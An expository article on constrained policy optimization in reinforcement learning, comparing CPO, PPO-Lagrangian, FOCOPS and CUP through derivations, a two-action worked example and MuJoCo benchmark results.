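# First-order and clipped methods for constrained policy optimization

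## Constrained reinforcement learning and the price of second-order updates

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called the cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate. For example, a robot arm might earn reward for each part it assembles and incur cost each time it strikes something. It must then assemble as many parts as it can while keeping the expected number of strikes under the limit.

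One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each strike and train as usual, but then the designer has to choose its size. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is still profitable. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets it.

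*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed how sensitive training can be to the size of a fixed penalty for unsafe behavior. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it violated the safety constraint by a wide margin, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The paper also introduced an algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), that uses a limit on unsafe behavior instead of a fixed penalty. Later researchers have largely kept CPO's formulation of the problem and tried to avoid its heavy computation.

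### The problem and its terms

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward, a cost and a new state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters θ. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the weight of later steps. The cost return J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under the policy,

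J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ],

and the reward return J_R(π) is the same sum over rewards. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. Solving the CMDP means finding the feasible policy with the highest J_R. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the methods.

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy that does no harm on most runs but a great deal on a few can still be feasible. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO by constraining a high quantile of the cost instead of its mean.

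For a small CMDP with known dynamics, linear programming finds the exact optimum. With a neural network and an unknown environment, algorithms improve the current policy in small steps, using data that the current policy has gathered. The advantage A_R(s,a) tells them which actions to favour: it is how much more reward action a brings in state s than the policy's average there. A_C(s,a) is the same for cost. The probability ratio r = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) compares a candidate new policy π′ with the old one on a single action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares them over all actions in a state,

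D_KL(π′‖π) = Σ_a π′(a|s) · log( π′(a|s)/π(a|s) ),

and equals zero only when the two agree. The policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over the states it visits, is at most δ form the trust region.

### A two-action example

In a problem with one state and γ = 0, only the immediate step counts. Suppose the agent can take a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, or a cautious action with reward 0 and cost 0. If it takes the risky action with probability p, then J_R = p and J_C = p. With a cost limit of 0.4, the best policy is p = 0.4.

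Now put a price ν on cost, a Lagrange multiplier, and let the agent maximize

p − ν(p − 0.4).

The slope in p is 1 − ν. At ν = 0.9 the agent does best with p = 1, which ignores the limit, and at ν = 1.1 it does best with p = 0, which gives up the reward. The slope is zero only at ν = 1, where p = 0.4 does as well as any other value, so the multiplier at the optimum is 1. The four-legged robot has the same problem, since a slightly wrong multiplier can change its behavior completely.

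The risky action has advantages A_R = A_C = 1 − p, and the cautious action has A_R = A_C = −p.

### The surrogate problem in CPO

CPO starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. For any two policies,

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ A^π(s,a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

Here ρ_π′ is the discounted distribution of states that the new policy visits, and A^π is the advantage under the old policy. The identity holds for both reward and cost. It measures how much better or worse the new policy is by averaging the old policy's advantages over the new policy's states and actions.

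Nobody has data from those states yet, because the new policy has not run. CPO therefore averages over ρ_π, the states that the old policy visited. It can also reuse the old policy's actions by weighting each one with the probability ratio r. What results is a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return from old data, and it matches the true return to first order for small changes of policy. The update then solves

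maximize E[ r·A_R(s,a) ]

subject to J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) · E[ r·A_C(s,a) ] ≤ d

and average D_KL(π′‖π) ≤ δ,

with every expectation over the old policy's states and actions. In the two-action example the cost surrogate works out to exactly p′, the new probability of the risky action, since with a single state the distribution of states cannot shift.

Elsewhere it does shift, and the surrogate can understate the cost. Achiam and colleagues proved that a policy solving this problem exactly has a cost return of at most

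d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)².

ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage, E[A_C(s,a)] with a drawn from π′. Roughly, it is the most that taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the old one could change the expected cost from any state. With ε_C held fixed, reducing the radius δ to a quarter of its size halves the permitted excess. This does not establish whether the excess is small enough for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

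The CPO paper also derives a stricter update, with a penalty on the KL divergence in both the objective and the cost constraint. This update never lowers the reward return and never breaks the limit, provided that the first policy is feasible. When γ is close to 1, however, the penalties grow so steep that the steps become too small to be useful. CPO instead uses a trust region, which allows larger steps but may let the policy exceed the limit.

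### What one CPO update involves

Even the relaxed problem is too hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates it around the current parameters. Write Δ for the change in parameters, g for the gradient of the reward surrogate, b for the gradient of the cost surrogate, and c for J_C(π) − d, the current excess over the limit (negative if there is slack). The reward and cost become straight lines and the KL divergence becomes a quadratic:

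maximize gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½·ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the action probabilities react to each pair of parameters. Because it carries curvature, CPO counts as a second-order method. When the cost constraint binds or has slack and the problem is feasible, the solution has the form

Δ = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb),

where λ is the multiplier on the trust region and ν the multiplier on cost. CPO computes both from scratch at every update, and with a single constraint it has a formula for them.

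Inverting H is the computationally demanding step. H has one row and one column per parameter, so a modest network of 10,000 parameters gives a matrix with 100 million entries. CPO avoids this inversion by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. It has to run the method again for H⁻¹b. It then does a backtracking line search, shrinking the proposed step until the sampled surrogates satisfy the constraints.

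The two-action example shows why the line search is needed. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, the log-odds of the risky action, and starts from p = 0.2 with a large radius of δ = 0.125. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p) = 0.16, so the linear approximation predicts that a step of 1.25 in θ will bring p exactly to the limit of 0.4. The step actually brings p to 0.466, which is over the limit, and the KL divergence to 0.178, which is over the radius. If the line search halves the step, p becomes 0.318 and both constraints hold. A smaller δ would have reduced the approximation error, but it would also have reduced the progress made in the step.

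Sometimes no step inside the trust region can satisfy the approximate cost constraint. CPO then drops the reward and takes the largest step that lowers the cost,

Δ = −√( 2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b,

again followed by a line search. In the example, from p = 0.9 with δ = 0.01, one such recovery step brings p down only to about 0.85. The agent needs many of them, with fresh data each time, before it can go back to earning reward under the limit.

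Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in CPO's update: the finite sample of data, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the inexact answer from conjugate gradient. Their own method, FOCOPS, removes all but the sampling error. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that CPO needs an extra inner optimization when there are several constraints, and that its recovery steps waste interactions with the environment. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that no theory covers the gap between the original problem and its convex approximation. The worst-case bound above applies to the exact problem, whereas CPO works only with the approximation.

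These critics were all promoting rival algorithms, but CPO's design supports much of what they claim. Besides using a line search and a recovery step, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint in most of their experiments by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. They meant this margin to absorb approximation and sampling errors, and it nearly did. Without it, CPO came close to the true limit but satisfied it less reliably.

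### PPO and the Lagrangian baseline

A cheaper way to keep updates small appeared the same year. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the reliability of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method from which CPO descends, without its second-order step. Their algorithm, PPO, maximizes

E[ min( r·A_R, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_R ) ],

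where clip holds the ratio inside the band from 1−ε to 1+ε, typically with ε = 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability beyond the band earns nothing more; if the advantage is negative, neither does lowering it below the band. The minimum keeps the unclipped term when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so that the gradient can undo the mistake. An ordinary gradient optimizer can make several passes over the same batch of data with this loss. On seven simulated robot tasks the clipped version reached an average normalized score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best KL penalty and −0.39 with no restraint at all. Clipping only takes away the incentive to move further, so it does not guarantee that the new policy stays within any given KL radius.

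PPO knows nothing of costs. The simplest way to add them is to charge for them, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, did this under the name PPO-Lagrangian. The algorithm seeks a policy that maximizes J_R − ν(J_C − d) while ν moves to minimize it. In practice it replaces A_R in the PPO loss with the combined advantage A_R − νA_C and, after each batch, updates the multiplier by

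ν ← max( 0, ν + α(J_C − d) ),

where α is a step size. The price goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and down while it has room to spare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price, and notes how little code the change takes and how easily the result oscillates.

The oscillation arises because the multiplier ν is a running total of past excesses, whereas CPO recomputes it at each update. In the two-action example, suppose the agent starts at the correct policy, p = 0.4, with ν = 0. Each update changes p by 0.1·(1−ν) and ν by p − 0.4, both computed from the previous values. At first ν is below its correct value of 1, so p climbs. By the sixth update p has reached 0.81, twice the limit, although ν has by then passed 1. The agent gets back under the limit only at the eleventh update, when ν is 2.6, and two updates later the policy no longer takes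 the risky action at all.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe this in terms of control engineering. The usual update is integral control, which responds to accumulated error. When poorly tuned, an integral controller oscillates a quarter-cycle behind the quantity it controls. In continuous time the example obeys p″ = −α(p − 0.4), the equation of a frictionless spring, so p oscillates around 0.4 indefinitely. Curvature in the reward and cost can damp the oscillation in richer problems, but here both are linear. Stooke and colleagues add to ν a term proportional to the current excess, with strength β. This contributes −βp′ to the equation and damps the oscillation. Another term responds to how fast the cost is changing. On a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the modified multiplier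 damped oscillations that had persisted throughout training with the usual one.

Slowing the multiplier down does not help. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require it to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the multiplier catches up. Starting with a high multiplier can reduce reward. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial ν of 1,000 on their simplest robot and got feasible policies with much less reward. A multiplier that works early in training can also become too low later. Their four-legged robot kept roughly to the limit under a plain multiplier until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then its costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

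Researchers are still proposing new solutions to the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the update with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and *PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a term for the cost's rate of change.

This evidence suggests that CPO should beat the Lagrangian baseline, and in 2017 it did, on a few simple tasks where both used trust-region updates. The result was reversed on Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm on 18 tasks with three random seeds per task and expressed the final scores relative to unconstrained PPO. CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward but also 59% of its excess over the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess to 2.6% but kept only 24% of the reward. TRPO-Lagrangian did slightly better on both measures, with 1.8% of the excess and 33% of the reward.

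The Lagrangian methods won clearly, because Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below any agent that keeps it. Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the benchmark, so rivalry does not explain the reversal. Safety Gym's tasks are more cluttered than the 2017 ones and their layouts change every episode, which may have made CPO's estimates worse, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, CPO's second-order updates had failed to keep the agent within the limit, which was their purpose. The Lagrangian methods' lagging multiplier kept costs down at the end of training, but it also removed three quarters of the reward.

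### Four cheaper replacements

FOCOPS first solves the surrogate problem over action probabilities rather than network parameters, then fits the network to the solution by gradient descent. Constrained Update Projection (CUP) first improves the reward, even if that takes the policy over the cost limit, then makes another first-order update to bring the cost back down. Penalized PPO (P3O) adds a penalty to a clipped PPO loss, equal to a factor κ times the estimated excess over the limit, or zero if there is no excess. Switching methods take gradient steps to increase reward when the measured cost return exceeds the limit by at most a tolerance η, and to reduce cost otherwise.

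## FOCOPS: solve in policy space, then project onto the network

CPO needs approximations because it expresses its update in network parameters, and action probabilities depend nonlinearly on those parameters. FOCOPS, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, first finds the best new policy without using the parameters, searching among all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent. It then trains the network to match that policy as closely as possible.

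The same three researchers had already developed this two-step scheme for problems without costs. *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018) applied it to the trust-region problem behind TRPO. "Supervised" refers to the second step, in which the network learns to reproduce a target distribution over actions in each state through ordinary supervised learning. FOCOPS adds the cost limit to the first step.

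### Why the policy-space problem is convex

Think of a policy as a table with one probability π(a|s) for every action in every state. The reward surrogate is then

Σ_s ρ(s) · Σ_a π(a|s)·A_R(s,a),

where ρ(s) is the share of its time that the current policy, π_k, spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Both ρ and A_R come from the current policy, so they stay constant during the update, and the surrogate is linear in the entries of the table. The cost surrogate is linear for the same reason. The KL divergence from π_k is convex in the new policy, and averaging it over states with fixed weights keeps it convex.

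The problem therefore has a linear objective and a convex set of permitted policies, meaning that if two policies satisfy both constraints, so does any policy that averages their action probabilities. So every local optimum is also a global optimum. This argument fails for network parameters, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their action probabilities.

Convexity also lets us replace the constraints with penalties weighted by Lagrange multipliers without changing the optimal value, provided that some policy satisfies the cost constraint and lies strictly inside the trust region. If the current policy is feasible, it meets both conditions because its divergence from itself is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume a feasible current policy in their theorem.

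### The closed-form solution

Put a price ν on cost and a price λ on KL divergence. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the new policy, the problem becomes

maximize E_s[ Σ_a π(a|s)·(A_R − νA_C) − λ·D_KL(π‖π_k) ].

With both prices fixed, nothing connects the probabilities in one state to those in another, so each state is a separate problem. In a single state, the quantity to maximize is

Σ_a π(a|s) · [ A_R − νA_C − λ·log( π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) ) ],

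and the probabilities must add up to 1. Let ζ be the multiplier on that last condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

A_R − νA_C − λ·log( π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) ) − λ + ζ = 0.

Neither λ nor ζ varies from action to action. The logarithm must therefore equal (A_R − νA_C)/λ plus a constant, and the solution is

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp( (A_R − νA_C)/λ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. In other words, the update multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor that grows with its combined advantage, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small λ puts nearly all the probability on the best action, while a large one leaves the policy almost unchanged. This is why λ is called the temperature, by analogy with a similar quantity in statistical physics.

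It remains to find the prices. Substituting π* into the full Lagrangian gives the dual function,

λδ + ν·(1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) + λ·E_s[ log Z(s) ],

and the correct λ and ν are the nonnegative values that minimize it. Its derivative with respect to ν is

(1−γ)(d − J_C(π_k)) − E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s drawn from ρ and a from π*.

The first term is the current policy's slack under the cost limit, scaled by 1−γ. The second is the change in cost that the surrogate predicts for π*, on the same scale. If the limit binds, the derivative is zero at the optimum, so the predicted change equals the slack. Corollary 2 of the FOCOPS paper mistakenly prints the reward advantage in place of A_C here; the last line of its proof has A_C.

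We can apply the formula to the two-action problem from the previous section, where the cost limit is 0.4. Suppose the agent takes the risky action with probability p = 0.3, and let λ = 1.5. The risky action has an advantage of 0.7 and the cautious action −0.3, for both reward and cost. With ν = 0, the formula multiplies the probability of the risky action by exp(0.7/1.5), about 1.59, and that of the cautious action by exp(−0.3/1.5), about 0.82. After rescaling, the target is p ≈ 0.455, which is over the limit. Raising ν to about 0.337 brings the target down to 0.4. This is well below 1, the value of ν at the optimum of the whole problem, because the KL penalty already limits how far the policy moves in a single update.

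### Fitting the network to the target

The network usually cannot represent π* exactly, and nobody can conveniently sample from π* either. FOCOPS therefore looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average divergence from the target,

L(θ) = E_s[ D_KL(π_θ‖π*) ].

Writing out π* inside the logarithm splits the divergence in each state into three parts:

D_KL(π_θ‖π*) = D_KL(π_θ‖π_k) − (1/λ)·E[ r·(A_R − νA_C) ] + log Z(s).

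The expectation is over the old policy's actions, and r is the probability ratio π_θ/π_k. The awkward term Z(s) does not depend on θ, so it disappears from the gradient. All that remains are quantities that the algorithm can compute from data it already has. For N sampled states and actions, the gradient estimate is

(1/N) · Σ_j [ ∇D_KL(π_θ‖π_k)[s_j] − (1/λ)·∇r_j·(A_R − νA_C) ] · I(s_j),

where I(s_j) is 1 if the divergence D_KL(π_θ‖π_k) in state s_j is at most δ, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary gradient optimizer can follow this estimate over several passes through the data. The Fisher matrix, the conjugate gradient method and the line search are all gone.

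Minimizing L(θ) amounts to maximizing the combined surrogate E[r·(A_R − νA_C)] minus λ times the KL divergence. This closely resembles the KL-penalized form of PPO, with an added cost penalty weighted by ν. Vuong and colleagues had noticed the same resemblance in their method, which has no cost term. They acknowledged that PPO's inventors had found a KL penalty inferior to clipping, but reported that their own version outperformed clipped PPO on Atari games.

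FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian are thus more similar than their derivations suggest. Both use a multiplier ν to combine the reward and cost advantages, and both adjust ν in the same way (see the next part). They differ mainly in how they stop the policy from moving too far. PPO-Lagrangian clips the probability ratio of each sampled action, while FOCOPS penalizes the KL divergence and drops states where the policy has already changed too much.

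### The practical shortcuts

In theory, each update should compute λ and ν by minimizing the dual function. That requires Z(s), which is an integral over many dimensions for a robot with continuous joint movements. Zhang and colleagues use simpler rules instead.

FOCOPS keeps λ constant throughout training, at a value chosen by trial runs (1.5 for the walking robots and 1.0 for the robots running in a circle). The exact λ would depend on δ and change from batch to batch. With a constant λ, the step size depends on the size of the advantages, so it helps that FOCOPS normalizes the advantages in each batch by their mean and standard deviation.

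The multiplier ν, on the other hand, has to adapt. After each batch the algorithm sets

ν ← ν + α(J_C(π_k) − d),

and moves the result back into the range from 0 to ν_max if it falls outside. In the experiments, ν started at 0, α was 0.01 and ν_max was 2. Apart from the cap, this is the PPO-Lagrangian rule.

With λ constant, δ no longer affects the target, so the algorithm enforces the trust region with the indicator I(s_j), which drops a sampled state from the gradient once the policy there has moved further than δ. Dropping a state removes both terms of its gradient, including the KL term that would pull the policy back. This stops the state from pushing the policy further but does not reverse the excess movement.

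The indicator is better justified in the earlier method of Vuong and colleagues, which limits the KL divergence to ε in every state and to δ on average. The exact solution uses a higher temperature in any state where the divergence would otherwise exceed ε. To simplify the algorithm, they used one temperature everywhere and dropped the states where the divergence exceeded ε. FOCOPS limits only the average, so the indicator is an extra precaution, with the same δ as its threshold.

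The algorithm makes up to ten passes over each batch, but stops early if the KL divergence, averaged over the sampled states, exceeds δ. The average can exceed δ only if the divergence at some states does, so by then some states are already past the threshold at which the indicator drops them, and the policy has left the trust region. Stopping prevents further drift on that batch but doesn't undo the last update.

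OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, adds a term to FOCOPS that rewards randomness in the policy. It also divides the combined advantage by 1+ν, a factor that appears in neither the derivation nor the published gradient. The division has the same effect as raising the temperature from λ to λ(1+ν), so at ν = 2 the temperature triples. This keeps a large multiplier from producing an equally large step, but it also makes the correction weaker than in the original formula.

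When λ and ν are exact, the FOCOPS target π* avoids every source of error in CPO except sampling, and Zhang and colleagues show that it satisfies CPO's worst-case bound on cost. The practical algorithm has further sources of error because it uses a temperature chosen from trial runs, an approximate multiplier and a network that may not fully reach the target.

### Why the multiplier reacts late

The rule for ν comes from the derivative of the dual function, with the term E[A_C] under π* set to zero. Zhang and colleagues cannot evaluate this term because they cannot sample from π*. They argue that π* is close to π_k, under which the average advantage is zero by definition. The average reward advantage under π_k is also zero, so the misprint in Corollary 2 does not affect the final rule.

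However, the missing term is the predicted change in cost from the update. Without it, the rule checks whether the old policy satisfies the limit, although the constraint is meant to restrict the new one. In the example, the slack at p = 0.3 is 0.1. With ν = 0, the target would raise the cost by 0.155, so the derivative of the dual function is 0.1 − 0.155 = −0.055, and minimizing the function requires a higher ν. The shortcut uses only the slack as the derivative. Because the slack is positive, the rule tries to lower ν, but ν is already 0 and stays there, so the target remains over the limit at 0.455.

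A small trust region can delay the violation by one update. Moving p from 0.3 to 0.455 gives a KL divergence of about 0.053, which exceeds the δ = 0.02 used in the speed-limit experiments. With that δ and sufficiently small gradient steps, the policy stops near p = 0.394, just under the limit. The policy is therefore still feasible in the next batch, so ν stays at 0 again and the second update takes p to about 0.49. The rule doesn't begin to raise the multiplier until the third update.

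After that, the multiplier builds up gradually, as it does in PPO-Lagrangian. Suppose α = 1 and the network matches its target exactly at every update, with no limit on the KL divergence. Starting again from p = 0.3 and ν = 0, p rises to 0.78 by the fifth update, falls back below 0.4 only at the ninth, and reaches 0.14 at the eleventh. Solving for the best policy in closed form does not prevent this oscillation, because the solution depends on the multiplier, which can still be wrong.

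*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same weakness, which it calls dual lag, in methods that alternate between policy and multiplier updates. In this small example, where Z is a sum of two terms, using the exact ν would avoid the delay. For robots, FOCOPS uses a rule that has this delay but needs only the measured cost of each batch.

### Experiments with speed limits and circles

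Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS in 2020 on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. In six tasks, the robots had to walk, hop or swim forward. The cost was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the cost that an unconstrained PPO agent incurred after training on a million samples. Two other tasks reused the circle and safe zone from the CPO paper, with a four-legged ant and a humanoid.

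The comparison included CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, with ten random seeds per algorithm and task. FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods each used the best cap on ν from the same set of candidates. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, followed by the average cost.

| Task | Cost limit | FOCOPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,830 / 102.75 | 1,406 / 100.25 | 1,291 / 98.78 | 1,586 / 107.82 |
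| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,612 / 152.36 | 1,471 / 150.05 | 1,141 / 151.53 | 1,622 / 164.93 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,953 / 81.84 | 1,167 / 80.39 | 1,434 / 81.29 | 750 / 87.57 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 4,530 / 18.63 | 3,953 / 15.83 | 471 / 18.89 | 4,062 / 19.23 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 31.9 / 25.29 | 20.3 / 23.88 | 29.7 / 24.72 | 21.2 / 28.57 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,486 / 81.27 | 1,040 / 78.12 | 2,074 / 81.70 | 1,153 / 80.79 |
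| Ant-Circle | 50 | 966 / 49.9 | 391 / 50.0 | 637 / 50.4 | 417 / 50.4 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 1,106 / 49.9 | 671 / 47.9 | 1,025 / 50.3 | 698 / 49.6 |

FOCOPS achieved the highest reward on every task except HalfCheetah, where TRPO-Lagrangian got slightly more but exceeded the cost limit by almost 9%. FOCOPS often outperformed CPO by a large margin, with more than twice the reward on Ant-Circle and Walker2d.

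FOCOPS finished slightly over the cost limit on two tasks, by 0.2% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Swimmer. In both cases the 95% confidence interval for its cost includes the limit, so the excess may be noise. The theorem assumes a feasible initial policy, but the initial policy on Swimmer was infeasible, and ν had to rise before the cost came down.

CPO, a second-order method, was the only algorithm whose average cost stayed at or below the limit on all eight tasks, although it had failed to satisfy its constraint on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues' ranking, which puts feasible agents first, would place CPO above FOCOPS on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. CPO's disadvantage here was its lower reward, even though its cost was often only slightly below the limit. On Walker2d, its cost was within 5% of the limit, but it earned less than half as much reward as FOCOPS.

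Because the losses are so similar, PPO-Lagrangian is the more informative comparison for the value of the KL penalty. It came close to FOCOPS on Swimmer and Humanoid-Circle but earned about a tenth as much reward on Humanoid. The gap was smaller in separate million-sample runs on the six speed-limit tasks, where FOCOPS averaged 73% of unconstrained PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 66% with its best cap. The size of FOCOPS's advantage depends heavily on the task and the training setup.

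Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained agents on ten random seeds unseen in training. For each algorithm, they chose the training run with the highest reward among those that met the limit at the end. FOCOPS again earned the highest reward on all the speed-limit tasks except Hopper, but its cost was above the limit on three of the six, by 2% on Ant, 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Humanoid. Only the Humanoid excess lies outside the confidence interval. Some of the excess probably comes from choosing the best of several noisy runs, since a run can meet the limit partly by luck. In Belouadah and colleagues' later tests on two navigation tasks, FOCOPS finished at a cost of about 31 against a limit of 25.

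### How much tuning FOCOPS needs

A constant temperature λ would be less useful if each new task required a long search for its value. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values from 0.1 to 5 on the speed-limit tasks. On average, the other nine yielded 7.4% less reward than the best value, 1.5. They conclude that FOCOPS is largely insensitive to λ. This is fair for values between 1 and 3, where average reward stayed between 70% and 73% of unconstrained PPO's, but at 0.1 it fell to 53%. The best value also varied by robot. Humanoid did best at 2.5, while Ant's reward peaked at a lower value.

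The cap on ν appears to matter even less, since removing it reduced average reward by only 0.3% compared with the best cap, which was 2. PPO-Lagrangian depended more on its cap, and its reward fell from 66% to 55% of unconstrained PPO's without one.

A cap that is too low can instead leave the agent over the cost limit, which reward figures alone do not show. With ν_max = 1, FOCOPS earned slightly more reward than with ν_max = 2, but its cost rose to 61% of unconstrained PPO's on HalfCheetah and 62% on Swimmer, above the 50% limit. The multiplier could not rise high enough to make staying under the limit worthwhile. In the two-action example, any cap below 1 has the same effect. The risky action remains the better choice even after the penalty, so repeated updates push its probability towards 1 however long the agent has been over the limit.

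## CUP: improve the policy first, then correct its cost

FOCOPS combines reward and cost in a single target, so a wrong multiplier distorts the whole update. Constrained Update Projection (CUP) handles reward first, then cost.

Yang, Ji and colleagues introduced CUP in February 2022 under the name Conservative Update Policy. They later revised its bounds, changed how the first step works in practice, and retitled the paper *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*.

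### The two steps

Call the current policy π_k. Step 1 looks for an intermediate policy, π_{k+½}, that maximizes

E[ r·A_R ] − α·√D_KL(π_k‖π),

where the KL divergence is an average over the states that π_k visits, and α sets how heavily the objective penalizes change. Step 2 then looks for the policy π closest to π_{k+½}:

minimize D_KL(π_{k+½}‖π)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (1/(1−γ̃))·E[ r·A_C ] + β·√D_KL(π_k‖π) ≤ d.

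The first two terms of the constraint are a cost surrogate like CPO's, but with an adjusted discount factor γ̃, which is explained in the part after next. The third term is a safety margin.

The intermediate policy may far exceed the cost limit, but CUP never runs it in the environment. CUP collects one batch of data with π_k and uses it for both steps.

Both FOCOPS and CUP have a step called projection. FOCOPS projects an ideal policy onto the set of policies that the network can represent. CUP works with network parameters throughout and projects onto the set of policies that satisfy the cost constraint.

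CUP takes its order of steps from Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), a second-order algorithm that Tsung-Yen Yang and three colleagues published in 2020. PCPO uses the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO. With g and b again the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and c the current excess over the limit, its first step is

Δ₁ = √( 2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g) ) · H⁻¹g,

and its projection subtracts

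max( 0, (c + bᵀΔ₁)/(bᵀL⁻¹b) ) · L⁻¹b.

L is the Fisher matrix H if PCPO measures distance by KL divergence, and the identity matrix if it measures distance between parameters. Either way, PCPO needs H⁻¹g. It also projects onto a linear approximation of the limit. In the two-action example, with p = 0.3, a limit of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the first step takes p to 0.461 and the projection brings it back to 0.408, slightly over the limit. In principle, CUP avoids this error by applying gradient descent to the surrogate itself.

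### What the margin is for

The cost surrogate assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. Suppose a robot enters a hazardous area with probability 0.1 and, once inside, hits something with probability 0.1. The expected number of collisions is 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.5, the expected number rises to 0.25, but the surrogate gives only 0.09 (ignoring discounting). It includes the extra visits at the old collision rate and the higher collision rate at the old number of visits, but omits the effect of the higher rate on the extra visits.

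The margin β·√D_KL(π_k‖π) allows for this error, which depends on how far the action probabilities have moved. The margin uses a square root because, by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D_KL/2).

In the two-action example with p = 0.3, let α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Step 1 takes p all the way to about 0.90. Without a margin, the projection would bring it back to 0.4. With the margin, the new p has to satisfy

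p + 0.1·√D_KL(π_k‖π) ≤ 0.4,

which stops it near 0.387, where the KL divergence is 0.0165 and the margin is 0.013. The margin depends on the size of the change, so it shrinks as the policy approaches the limit. A second update starting from 0.387 reaches about 0.398. This small problem has only one state, so the surrogate is already exact and the margin merely slows the agent down. In the hazard example it would have something to protect against.

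### Generalized advantage estimation

Up to now the advantages A_R and A_C have been exact quantities, but an algorithm has to estimate them from data. Most of these methods use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and four colleagues published in 2016. It relies on a second network that learns V(s), the expected return from state s. After each step, the temporal-difference error measures how much better the step turned out than V predicted:

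u_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The GAE estimate of the advantage adds up the current error and later ones with decreasing weights:

u_t + (γλ_GAE)·u_{t+1} + (γλ_GAE)²·u_{t+2} + …

At λ_GAE = 0, the estimate uses only one observed step and relies on V for everything after that, so it has little noise but is biased by inaccuracies in V. At λ_GAE = 1, the predictions after the first cancel out, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(s_t). This removes the bias but adds the noise of the whole run. Values in between trade bias against noise. With γ = 0.99 and λ_GAE = 0.95, an error ten steps later still has a weight of about 54%. For the cost advantage, the algorithm replaces rewards with costs and trains another network to predict them.

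CPO's bound assumes exact advantages, although FOCOPS and other methods were already using GAE in their experiments. Yang and colleagues derived bounds for surrogates that contain the GAE advantage. They replace the ordinary state distribution with one in which the agent jumps several steps at a time, with a jump of n steps having probability (1−γλ_GAE)(γλ_GAE)ⁿ⁻¹. The discount factor per jump is

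γ̃ = γ(1−λ_GAE)/(1−γλ_GAE).

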